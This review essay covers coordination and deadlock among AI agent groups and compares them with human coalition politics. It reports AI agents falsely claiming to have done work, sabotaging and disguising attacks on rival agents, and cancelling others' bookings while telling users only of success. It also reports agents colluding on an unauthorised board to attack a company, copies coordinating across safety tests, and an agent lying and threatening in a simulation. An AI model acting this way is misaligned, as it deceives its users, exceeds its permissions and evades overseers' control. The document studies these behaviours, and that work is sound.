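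Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent acted as if its partner were not doing the work it had clearly described. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. Most of the rest involved unanswered questions or missing information. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the report because it could not see the first agent's copy of the code.

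In Fearon's account of war, promises fail because one side will gain by breaking them. These agents gained nothing by breaking theirs, since missing code could make the whole task fail. Penalties for cheating would therefore be a poor remedy. Showing the partner the actual code would guard against both carelessness and bad faith. Replacing an agent causes a further difficulty. *Relic* (2026) points out that if two coding agents agree on a procedure and one is then replaced, the new agent does not automatically inherit the agreement.

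Some agents behave like rivals even when their instructions give them a common goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) set up groups of ten agents that each needed information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller o3-mini and 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

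To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, the o3 groups reached 95 per cent. When software made every request and the agents answered, the groups reached only 15 per cent. The o3 agents were good at asking for information and using it, but bad at sharing it. The private reasoning of agents in weak groups suggested that they often withheld information deliberately. Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, which may have encouraged it to see the others as competitors. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models that had been withholding information.

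The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer ones may share more readily. But o3's behaviour is a reason not to classify failures by the agents' instructions alone, because an agent may not be pursuing the goal it was given.

### A budget too small for everyone

Real conflicts of interest appear when each agent works for a different user, as in the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. In one scenario, four users had 92 jobs between them and shared a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

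| User | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 72 million | These 40 tests are evidence for Monday's launch review |
| Viktor | 54 million | These ten experiments are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 72 million | These are routine tests, so drop as many as you need |
| Rosa | 90 million | This can wait until Friday |

One sensible plan is to run all of Nadia's tests and Viktor's first five experiments, which together need 99 million tokens. Under the scoring rules, those five experiments provide about four-fifths of the value of all ten of Viktor's.

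All 92 jobs start automatically, and each needs about 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the jobs use up the budget after about five hours, when almost none has finished, so the disagreement point is close to zero for everyone. The plan would help Nadia and Viktor a lot and leave Omar and Rosa hardly worse off than under the default, so a small allowance for Omar and Rosa could make it benefit all four. Failure to act therefore looks like a bargaining failure, and not just a low total score.

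Across all 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5 teams that could not communicate achieved 7 per cent of the best possible value, and Claude Sonnet 5 teams achieved 2 per cent. When they could exchange messages, Opus 5 teams still achieved less than half as much as a single coordinator, and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a coordinator. The coordinators also fell well short of the maximum, so some of the difficulty came from the planning itself.

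Refusals do not seem to explain most of the gap. Like Sonnet 5 agents, GPT-5.6 Sol agents often did nothing in large teams. The share that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. In 96 per cent of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent tried to change anything in the last third of the night. The lower scores of large teams were also linked to tokens used on jobs that never finished. The agents' interests conflicted, but many agents never made or refused an offer.

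Too much activity can also waste a shared resource. Agents flooded Anthropic's job queue, each checking it up to 30 times a second. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might help agents agree on a protocol, if they are inclined to use it.

Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. This raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 per cent of the best possible value, whether the lead controlled the jobs itself or only advised the others. When they also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

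That last comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but told the coordinator to do its best for everyone. The users had also told their agents to follow the lead's decisions, so having a lead reduced the agents' need to agree, and the experiment does not show that they would have chosen a lead themselves.

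### Deciding who gives way

A lead that does not know whose work matters most can worsen a team's results. In the hardest version of the experiment with software changes competing for a release, four changes needed 130 minutes of checks on one machine. Only 105 minutes remained before the deadline, so one change had to be left out. Teams achieved 65 per cent of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 55 per cent with Sonnet 5, while either model achieved 79 per cent as coordinator. Adding a lead without any guidance lowered the teams' scores to 38 per cent with Opus 5 and 44 per cent with Sonnet 5.

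Even in this version, Opus 5 agents needed only to know the release manager's order of priority to reach 97 per cent without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents with the same information reached only 67 per cent, but this rose to 95 per cent when the researchers also told the owner of the last change on the list to stand down. A ranking helps little if the agent at the bottom keeps using the machine. With Opus 5, however, the extra instruction lowered the score to 83 per cent. Each of these results rests on only four or five runs.

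In another experiment, between 17 and 52 agents tried to get appointments for their users at a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment and rebook it. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70 per cent of urgent patients, and a coordinator succeeded for 85 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 57 and 93 per cent. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol almost disappeared when each patient gave all the facts in one call, so scattered information caused much of the teams' difficulty.

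Opus 5 agents often failed to act on facts they had. For 57 per cent of the urgent patients they missed in the version with scattered facts, the agent handling the case had all the relevant information by its last action. No agent had refused these patients, but the one handling the case usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better when agents could not message each other directly, although they could still read shared patient notes.

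Clearer rules helped the agents. Paliskara and colleagues told them to insist on same-day appointments for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to finish booking before ending a call. Across all the clinic scenarios, this raised success from 71 to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both results were better than those of coordinators without the new instructions. With the rule about urgent patients, the agents did not have to work out whose claim came first in each case.

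Agents can also fail by deciding too soon. In a test with shared food orders and travel bookings, one user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Other agents almost always received a message about the request before the order went through, but the agent placing the order had seen the message only about half to two-thirds of the time. When researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 46 per cent of the reruns honoured the request. This rose to 73 per cent when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

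### Three agents and one program

Compromise is much harder when only one agent can carry out its instructions. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes how this could arise in ordinary programming when several people each give a task to their own agent and none of the agents knows about the others.

Anthropic created a severe version of this situation with three copies of one Claude model. It told one copy to rewrite a program in Rust, another to rewrite the same program in Go, and the third to rewrite it in TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine, but the program ran on a shared fourth machine. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

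Every model soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. They had mistaken conflicting instructions for hostility, so part of the problem was hidden information. That information was unusually simple, and each agent could have explained itself by saying what its user had asked for.

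Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out of the shared machine |
| Passivity | All the agents but one gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stop or on a way to settle the matter |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours |

Most runs with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or without a settlement. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's chart that force ended about 60 per cent of the runs with each. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, which are more capable, mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

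That figure includes some runs in which the agents fought first. In these, one agent shut the others out, then reversed what it had done and made peace. This is surprising under bargaining theory, because an agent that already controls the machine has no need to reopen talks. The most likely explanation is that the agent cared about more than winning, and changed course once it understood that its rivals were also following instructions.

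In many truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. This left the choice of language undecided, but it was sensible because the agents had no good way of knowing which user should give way. Such a truce stops the damage, but the dispute is resolved only if someone has the authority to settle it and answers in time.

Agents from other developers also take resources from tasks that are using them. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that required something already in use, such as computer memory or a meeting room. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent finished its own task and made the existing one fail. In about a third of those cases, its final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. One agent needed a room for a client meeting, so it cancelled another team's regular meeting and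 told its user only that the booking had succeeded. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made such disruption less common but did not stop it.

These agents never faced a rival that could bargain, because the existing task was only a running program or a calendar entry. The results show how readily agents override a claim when nobody defends it, but not whether the same agents would have made a deal with an agent defending it.

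### Settling the matter by contest

In several runs with Mythos 5, the three agents agreed to test how well the program performed in each language and keep the winning version. A contest like this, as with drawing lots, gives an indivisible prize to one party without a fight, but unlike a fair draw, it can favour whoever chooses what to measure.

The agent working in Rust understood this. In its private reasoning, it expected Rust to win a performance test and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to look as if it were shopping for a favourable measure. Rust is known for producing fast programs, but Go or TypeScript might have done better on a test of how easily the users' staff could maintain the code. By arguing over the criteria, the agents would have been arguing over the program itself. Torges described the same difficulty with rules of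 fairness, where each party prefers the rule that benefits it.

The contests succeeded because the other agents accepted a measure that sounded neutral. They then accepted the result, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned the work their users had asked for. Powell's analysis of indivisible prizes suggests that a loser may break such an agreement if it could still gain by fighting. The losing agents kept to theirs, perhaps because giving up a task did them little harm.

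*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' deal denied two of the three users what they had asked for. The program could be written in only one of the three requested languages, so two users would have been disappointed under any outcome. A stronger objection is that the agents made the choice themselves, using a test that one of them had proposed because it expected to win.

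An agent that gives up its user's claim this easily will seldom cause a deadlock, but it is a poor negotiator. Users who discover this may tell their agents to hold out, or choose agents that do so without being told. Truces could then become less common even if the models got better at understanding each other.

### Are newer models better at settling disputes?

The change from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 is large and, with 120 runs per model, unlikely to be due to chance. It is good evidence that copies of a capable model can stop a damaging conflict without a person or program in charge. The cause is less clear, though one guess, from a LessWrong post about the results, is that Anthropic deliberately trained its models to cooperate. If so, other developers' models might not improve similarly without similar training.

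Anthropic does not assume that cooperation comes with general ability. It notes that the Mythos models often shut out their rivals before making peace, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. Yadav and colleagues found no significant relationship between general ability and group performance, though they compared only eight models, all of them older. Restraint is evidently a different skill from reaching a good joint plan, since Opus 5 never took over another user's jobs in the shared-budget experiment, yet its teams still lost most of the available value.

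Newer models also sometimes avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together over 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few of these became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on each other's code. Working separately is reasonable when agents can divide the work, but it cannot help three agents that must agree on one language.

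The language experiment also does not show how common such disputes are, because Anthropic wrote the contradictory instructions and gave every agent enough control over the shared machine to shut out the others. It does not test whether systems from different developers would trust each other's explanations, since all three agents in each run were copies of one Claude model. A closer test of coalition deadlock would put models from rival developers on the same machine, with users who had told them not to give way.

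## Agent groups observed in open-ended use

Instead of setting up a dispute, some projects give agents computers and broad goals, then watch what they do for days or months.

### AI Village

AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. AI Digest, the charity behind it, gives each agent its own computer, internet access and email account, and puts the agents in a group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, reports 27 agents working eight hours a day. They run on models from competing developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

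Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents usually get a new goal each week. Most goals are shared, such as organising an event, but some are competitive. People typically announce the goal and send one to four more messages during the week. After every 40 actions, the software encourages an agent to write notes on what to remember, and the agent then continues from those notes.

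The agents came closest to a contest for power in January 2026, when AI Digest asked them to elect a leader to choose that week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes the election, though a model wrote the account and it may contain errors. GPT-5 planned an online ballot, but nobody published the form. Fifty minutes after the deadline, the agents voted in the chat instead, and each could approve several candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek then won a runoff with seven of the eight votes.

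The tie came from overlapping support rather than rival camps. The Village had about 11 agents at the time, and the three candidates received 27 approvals between them. Even if all 11 agents voted, at least five must have approved all three candidates. The stakes were also low, since the winner would only choose a project for the week. DeepSeek chose a text adventure game, and the others started building it at once.

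The agents divided the work on the game themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 took each repair through testing, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote increasingly elaborate checks. They needed four rounds of repairs because each of the first three left problems or created new ones. Dividing the work may not have helped much. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that, in a few trials, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

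Agents also helped each other when they were supposed to compete. In a contest to complete as many games as possible in a week, they announced which games they were beating, and others copied those choices and scored more than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the contest without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they found. This comparison is better evidence than most of the Village's history because it shows how agents behaved with and without a way to talk.

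### Stalls without opponents

Agents in the Village have lost a lot of time to stalls, but most of the documented stalls were not caused by a refusal to compromise. OpenAI's o3 once invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. AI Digest reports that in August 2025 the agents could not share a working link to an online form for two days, until a person found the right address.

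In a debate tournament the following month, AI Digest told the agents to choose their teammates and form two opposing teams, with one agent as judge. The agents produced sophisticated arguments about AI policy but struggled with the timing rules and forfeited speeches. They then abandoned the debates to document supposed software bugs, although a person repeatedly told them to return to the task. They could not reproduce 48 per cent of the bugs they reported. The groups stalled, but this was not a deadlock because they had not disagreed over terms.

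Too much agreement sometimes hindered the agents. When they discussed what they might ask people to do in the physical world, one proposed a giant artwork and another suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, they had praised each other's ideas and expanded them into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. The plan failed because it was too ambitious. No agent had blocked anything, and a few objections might have produced a plan they could carry out.

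Kozobarich compares this to an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. A group like this can look deadlocked because it makes few decisions, even if its members would have accepted several of the available policies.

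Other Village agents stopped working. When one announced that it was finishing for the day, others often followed. The operators eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. These stoppages resemble the inaction in the shared-budget experiment, where many agents never made an offer.

### Votes against a single member

The agents became less trusting during a game that gave some of them a secret reason to cause trouble. While they built a role-playing game together, each agent rolled a virtual die every morning. An agent that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code, and the group could vote out any agent it suspected.

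DeepSeek thought the uneven indentation of GPT-5's code contained a coded message about eggs. There was no such message, but the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand. One wrote in its notes that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have technical problems.

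The same group could also give in too easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the records, but Sonnet 4.5 kept denying it. Some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

In all three cases, the group settled on a shared view instead of splitting into lasting factions. Copies of a single model can do this because they respond alike, but here the agents ran on different models. The game is still a poor test of coalitions with conflicting interests, because its rules gave the agents a reason to suspect individuals and let them act on weak evidence.

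### Agents with different owners

All the Village agents work for the same organisation, whereas those in *Agents of Chaos*, a live study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (February 2026), had individual owners. The six agents had email accounts, lasting memory and broad control of their own machines. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They were spread across two chat servers, and for two weeks twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

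Most of the failures involved people misleading agents, but agents also passed unsafe practices to each other and, in one case, damaging claims about a person. *Conversable Complexity*, a review of research on agent groups, describes such effects as multi-agent amplification. Kozobarich recounts a subtler problem. Two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them, but both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have controlled, and each treated the other's agreement as independent confirmation.

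None of this was a failed negotiation, and the study gave the agents few chances to negotiate. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, so the agents could have pursued their own plans, but they rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act independently. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They did not try to measure how often anything happened.

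A Cosmos Institute project came closer to everyday bargaining on behalf of different people. *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes agents that represented the residents of a human community. The agents wrote 469 public posts and worked on a constitution. A matching service found 9,688 possible connections between residents and suggested 572 of them, of which 147 led to conversations. The reported failures included invented personal details. But an introduction needs only two willing people, and if they decline, everyone else can carry on as before, whereas a group that must agree on one budget can't go on so easily without agreement.

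Agents that work for rival organisations would provide a closer test, but they are only beginning to deal with one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that such dealings can produce failures that no single organisation's controls cover. They also point to gaps in the evidence on how groups of agents fail.

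### Incidents in which agents joined forces

The best-known recent incidents involved too much cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation reviewed three of them in August 2026. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that coordinated across separate safety tests. It also describes a hacking group that divided an espionage campaign among copies of Claude, a case in which people had organised the cooperation.

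The third and largest incident happened in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

By these totals, five in twelve agents did not take part in the attack, but many of them were probably inactive at the time rather than choosing to abstain. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Many participants recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

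The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how readily a typical agent would join. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Anderson suggests that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their test. The agents on the board had a common aim, and each could use what the others discovered without leaving less for the rest. So they had much less to bargain over than A, B and C, only one of which could get the computing time.

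The agents that abstained did not organise opposition either. When Anderson wrote the review, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. Better-behaved systems won't necessarily form a bloc against the rest, since an agent may refuse to join a harmful coalition and still do nothing to oppose it.

The agents developed ways to object to each other's plans. They could veto a proposed step or ask others to hold off, and METR found that agents often complied. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead because none had arrived. Treating silence as consent prevents absent agents from causing a deadlock, but leaves them unable to protect their interests. In other cases, agents ignored requests to wait and disrupted each other's work, even though they shared an aim.

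OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer to one another, but other training could have the opposite effect. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out. Whether agents cooperate or fight may therefore change from one version of a model to the next, even if their general ability does not.

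### Why a deadlock could go unrecorded

None of these records contains a case of rival AI coalitions stuck in a negotiation. That is weak evidence against the possibility, because few of the groups had both conflicting interests and a decision they had to make together. There were also few cases. AI Village pursued 16 goals in 2025, and even if each had been a fair test and none had ended in deadlock, the true rate of deadlock could still have been as high as about 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

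The operators also removed some likely sources of trouble. They retired o3 after it had spent months spreading false information, and they sometimes stepped in when agents got stuck. But human intervention does not always end a stall. When the Village agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, they took a human's correction as an attempt to deceive them.

Most of these projects have no control group. AI Village usually runs one copy of each model, so researchers cannot use its history to separate a model's general tendencies from habits that one agent picked up. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of apparent software errors in its notes and came to expect more of them, which a fresh copy might not have done. Fortune (2026) reports a similar problem in Emergence World, a simulated society whose makers wanted to study how coalitions form. It ran for 15 days with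 each of four model families and once with a mixture. The outcomes differed greatly, but with only one run of each, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance.

Dramatic events are also more likely to be reported. Investigators have a reason to examine an attack by hundreds of agents, but a group that fails to agree may leave only an unfinished task. A count of AI incidents could therefore miss most stalls, just as a count of strikes misses most disputes in American wage talks.

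Complete transcripts would give a better picture, and AI Digest has released more than a year of them to researchers. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies agents in another simulated world, labels when agents form or break a coalition, challenge a leader or compete for the same resource. Researchers could apply these labels to the Village transcripts, and add labels for offers and refusals, to see how many of the Village's unfinished projects began as disagreements.

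## Deadlock in human factional politics

Unlike AI groups, political parties and parliaments have hundreds of documented cases in which rival factions had to agree and took months or years to do so. Political scientists mainly give three explanations for these delays. Too many factions may hold a veto, each faction may be waiting for another to accept the burden of a settlement, or a negotiator may be unable to get its own side to agree.

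### Vetoes and the status quo

In a simple example, five parties with equal numbers of seats are deciding how much to spend on defence. Their preferred budgets are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 billion, and each prefers the option closest to its own figure. If the present budget is 50 billion, no majority will vote to change it, because three parties oppose any cut and three oppose any increase. With a single issue like this, the parties also avoid the majority cycles that occur in divide-the-dollar.

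If the current budget is 65, the parties at 10, 30 and 50 can outvote the others and cut it. But if the parties at 30, 50 and 70 form a government in which each has a veto, the party at 70 blocks any cut and the other two block any increase. Such a government can't change any budget from 30 to 70.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used this kind of reasoning to compare parliaments, presidencies and coalitions. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each player's members become more alike. But not every veto player makes change harder. In the example, the party at 50 could lose its veto without any effect, because the party at 30 or the party at 70 would also block any change that it would. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed".

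A budget stuck at 65 is a bargaining failure only if the parties have missed a deal that all of them would prefer. If defence is the only thing they can trade, they have missed none, because any change would leave some member of the government worse off. It becomes a failure if they could have linked defence to another issue, or if the default is something worse than the present policy, such as no budget at all. Many people who complain about political gridlock do not make this distinction, and counting unchanged laws would greatly overstate how often factions miss a deal.

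In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the liberum veto allowed a single deputy to end a session of parliament, the Sejm, and cancel every law the session had passed, including those nobody opposed. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Anyone who wanted to stop a reform, including a foreign government, could do so by bribing one deputy.

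The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose Sejm decided by majority. A Sejm of this kind adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. By then Poland had lost territory to its neighbours, and they took the rest by 1795. Tsebelis argues that a system unable to change its policies is more likely to lose its government or collapse. Poland fits the argument, although such powerful neighbours might have destroyed a better-run state too.

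### Waiting for someone else to pay

Factions can also stall when they all agree that the status quo must end. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why countries let inflation and debt grow for years before raising the taxes that everyone knows are coming. They explain the delay as a war of attrition, in which each faction holds out, hoping another will give in first and bear most of the tax burden.

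Suppose two factions must find 100 million in new taxes, and whichever gives in first will pay 70 million and the other 30 million. Outlasting the other side is therefore worth 40 million. Until one gives in, each faction loses money to inflation every month, and only that faction knows how much. A faction losing 4 million a month does best to wait as long as it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the other will give in during the next month. A faction losing 10 million a month needs a 25 per cent chance, so it gives in earlier. With each month that passes without a concession, both factions learn that their opponent is tougher than they had hoped, until one of them gives in.

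The delay occurs only when the bill will be split unevenly and the factions don't know which of them is suffering more. If the split were even, nobody would gain by waiting. If everyone knew which faction was suffering more, that faction would give in at once, since it could not expect to win. A more unequal split lengthens the expected delay, as does anything that makes waiting more comfortable, such as wages that rise automatically with prices.

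Several episodes fit this pattern. In 1926 the French prime minister Raymond Poincaré ended a financial crisis with a programme much like one that had failed in 1924. Israel's successful stabilisation plan of July 1985 also contained many measures its government had previously rejected. In such cases the terms had hardly improved, but the losing side had less reason to keep fighting.

However, Alesina and Drazen fix the unequal split of the tax burden in advance, so the factions cannot bargain over it. Their model explains why each faction would rather wait than take the larger share, but not why they don't agree to pay half each. Explaining that requires another cause, such as a disagreement over what counts as fair.

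A later test on a large sample of countries supports parts of the theory. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found in *Who Adjusts and When?* that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, at the start of a new government's term, and when the governing party had a large majority. Outside inducements such as International Monetary Fund loans had at most a weak effect.

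### Negotiators who need consent at home

Both accounts treat a faction as a single player, but its leader usually has to persuade other people to accept a deal. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with the other side and with their own supporters, and both must accept any deal. A side's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of deals its supporters would approve.

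Suppose two companies, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing time. A's board will approve any deal that gives A at least 40 units, and B's board wants at least 45 for B, so A's share can be anything from 40 to 55. A then requires a two-thirds board vote, which raises its minimum to 50. Any deal that passes will now give A at least 50 units, but the range of possible deals has shrunk to five units. If B adopts the same rule and its minimum rises to 55, no deal is possible.

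A negotiator whose supporters are hard to satisfy can get better terms, and so has a reason to exaggerate how hard they are to satisfy. American officials repeatedly warned Panama that a new canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Exaggeration also makes honest warnings hard to believe. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader means to keep a deal but can't because supporters reject it.

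Negotiating at home and abroad at the same time can also make agreement easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to lift controls on its oil prices. A minority within each government already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and foreign pressure helped that minority win. The governments carried out almost everything they had promised, and Putnam concludes that they probably would not have made these changes without the summit.

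Sweden's longest government formation followed the election of September 2018. Attempts to win consent for a government failed before one succeeded. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* (Bäck, Hellström and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the negotiations from 37 interviews with party leaders and other participants. Four centre-right parties had worked as a bloc since 2004, but they won one seat fewer than the left-wing bloc. Two of them, the Centre Party and the Liberals, refused to rely on the radical right. They still took almost three months to start serious talks with the Social Democrats because they were divided over abandoning their old partners.

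Those talks produced a deal in December, which the Centre Party's board and members of parliament rejected. The party's leader had tried to warn the Social Democrats that this would happen, but they thought it was a bluff. In January the same parties reached a deal with similar policies. The main difference was that the new deal set dates for each reform. This probably reassured the Centre Party, because it would support the new government from outside and could not carry out the reforms itself. The whole process took 134 days.

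### What delays governments

Government formation, in which several parties must divide power, is the best-measured kind of factional bargaining because its start and end dates are public. *The Duration of Cabinet Formation Processes in Western Multi-Party Democracies* (Diermeier and van Roozendaal, 1998), an early study of 304 formations in 13 countries, found durations consistent with bargaining between parties that do not fully know what the others want.

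Golder (2010), in *Bargaining Delays in the Government Formation Process*, studied 16 West European countries from 1944 to 1998. Uncertainty about which governments would be acceptable always caused delay, while more parties and wider ideological differences caused delay only when this uncertainty was high enough.

Newer and broader data are mostly consistent with this. *The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments* (Bromo 2026) covers 917 periods between full governments in 34 democracies from 1945 to 2020. They lasted 91 days on average when they included an election and 14 when they did not. Campaigns account for some of this gap, but even periods that began on election day averaged 54 days. An additional party lengthened the period by about 22 per cent after a regular election, but made almost no difference when the government changed without an election.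 Bromo weights parties by size, so a tiny party barely counts. Periods were also about 47 per cent longer in countries where parliament must approve a government after its appointment.

Ecker and Meyer (2017), in *Coalition Bargaining Duration in Multiparty Democracies*, studied 303 rounds of coalition talks and found that the parties' ideological closeness, their time in government together and their leaders' experience helped explain how long the talks took.

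These factors explain ordinary delays much better than extreme ones. Bäck and colleagues' statistical model predicted 48 days for Sweden, just over a third of the actual time, and greatly underestimated Europe's other record delays. This is a serious limitation when applying the findings to AI systems, where the concern is the rare deadlock that lasts.

The longest of these stalls was in Belgium, which took 541 days to form a government after the election of 13 June 2010. Bromo counts 593 days from the previous prime minister's resignation. The N-VA, the largest party among Dutch speakers, wanted to move many national powers to the regions, which the French-speaking parties resisted. Such a transfer needed two-thirds of parliament and a majority in each language group, so either group could block it.

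The parties could also bear to wait because the outgoing ministers stayed in office and even got a budget through parliament, while the regional governments ran as usual. Van Mulders and colleagues' simulated Flemish talks had to produce a text after four rounds, but nothing forced the real parties to finish. In July 2011 the N-VA rejected a compromise, and the other parties continued without it. They agreed on a new budget in late November, a day after a rating agency downgraded Belgium's debt, and a six-party government took office on 6 December.

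### How often people fail to agree

Human failure rates vary greatly with what counts as failure and what happens without a deal. Some of the figures below come from older research that Andric used to judge whether AI negotiators behaved like people.

| Setting | What counts as failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | The offer is refused and nobody gets anything | About 16% |
| Large US wage negotiations, 1970–1989 | Strike | 10% |
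| The same negotiations | Work continues under the expired contract | 47% |
| Negotiated rulemaking in the US | No full consensus | About two-thirds |
| Government formation in Western Europe since 1945 | Takes more than three months | Under 5% |

In negotiated rulemaking, a government agency invites the affected parties to agree on a new regulation before it adopts one. Parties that fall short of full consensus can still settle most of the issues, and the agency can write the rule without them, so the high failure rate is less alarming than it looks. People seem more willing to hold out when the outcome without a deal is tolerable, as it was in most of the wage disputes, but the settings in the table differ in too many other ways to prove this.

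Nearly all the formation processes eventually produced a government. A count of completed formations does not show how many better agreements the parties missed, and it includes hurried, unstable coalitions as successes.

### How factional deadlocks end

A deadline can break a deadlock only if every faction dislikes what happens if they miss it. Bulgaria's constitution requires the president to dissolve parliament after repeated failures to form a government. This happened twice in 2021, and the country needed three elections and 254 days to get a government. Each new election gave the parties another chance to improve their position, so missing the deadline did little to punish them.

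A default can instead give the decision to someone. In Germany in 1923, a new law let the government impose taxes and spending cuts by decree, and it ended the hyperinflation within weeks, but the factions lost control of the terms. Groups can also change the rule that gives each member a veto. The European Community's governments had long decided by unanimity, but the Single European Act of 1987 allowed more decisions by a large majority. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. Tsebelis credits the change of rule, but the governments had to agree unanimously to make it, which suggests they already wanted much of what followed.

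Other disputes end when one faction offers another something it wants in return for agreement. The Bonn summit worked because each government got something it wanted on a different issue. In Spain, Pedro Sánchez stayed in power after the July 2023 election partly by promising an amnesty to Catalan separatists, whose votes he needed. Such trades are easiest when the factions care about different things.

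Some deadlocks end because a bloc splits, as in Sweden, when the Centre Party and the Liberals left their allies, and in Belgium, when the other Flemish parties stopped waiting for the N-VA. Many of the others end through exhaustion, as in France in 1926.

### Would AI systems be more or less prone to deadlock?

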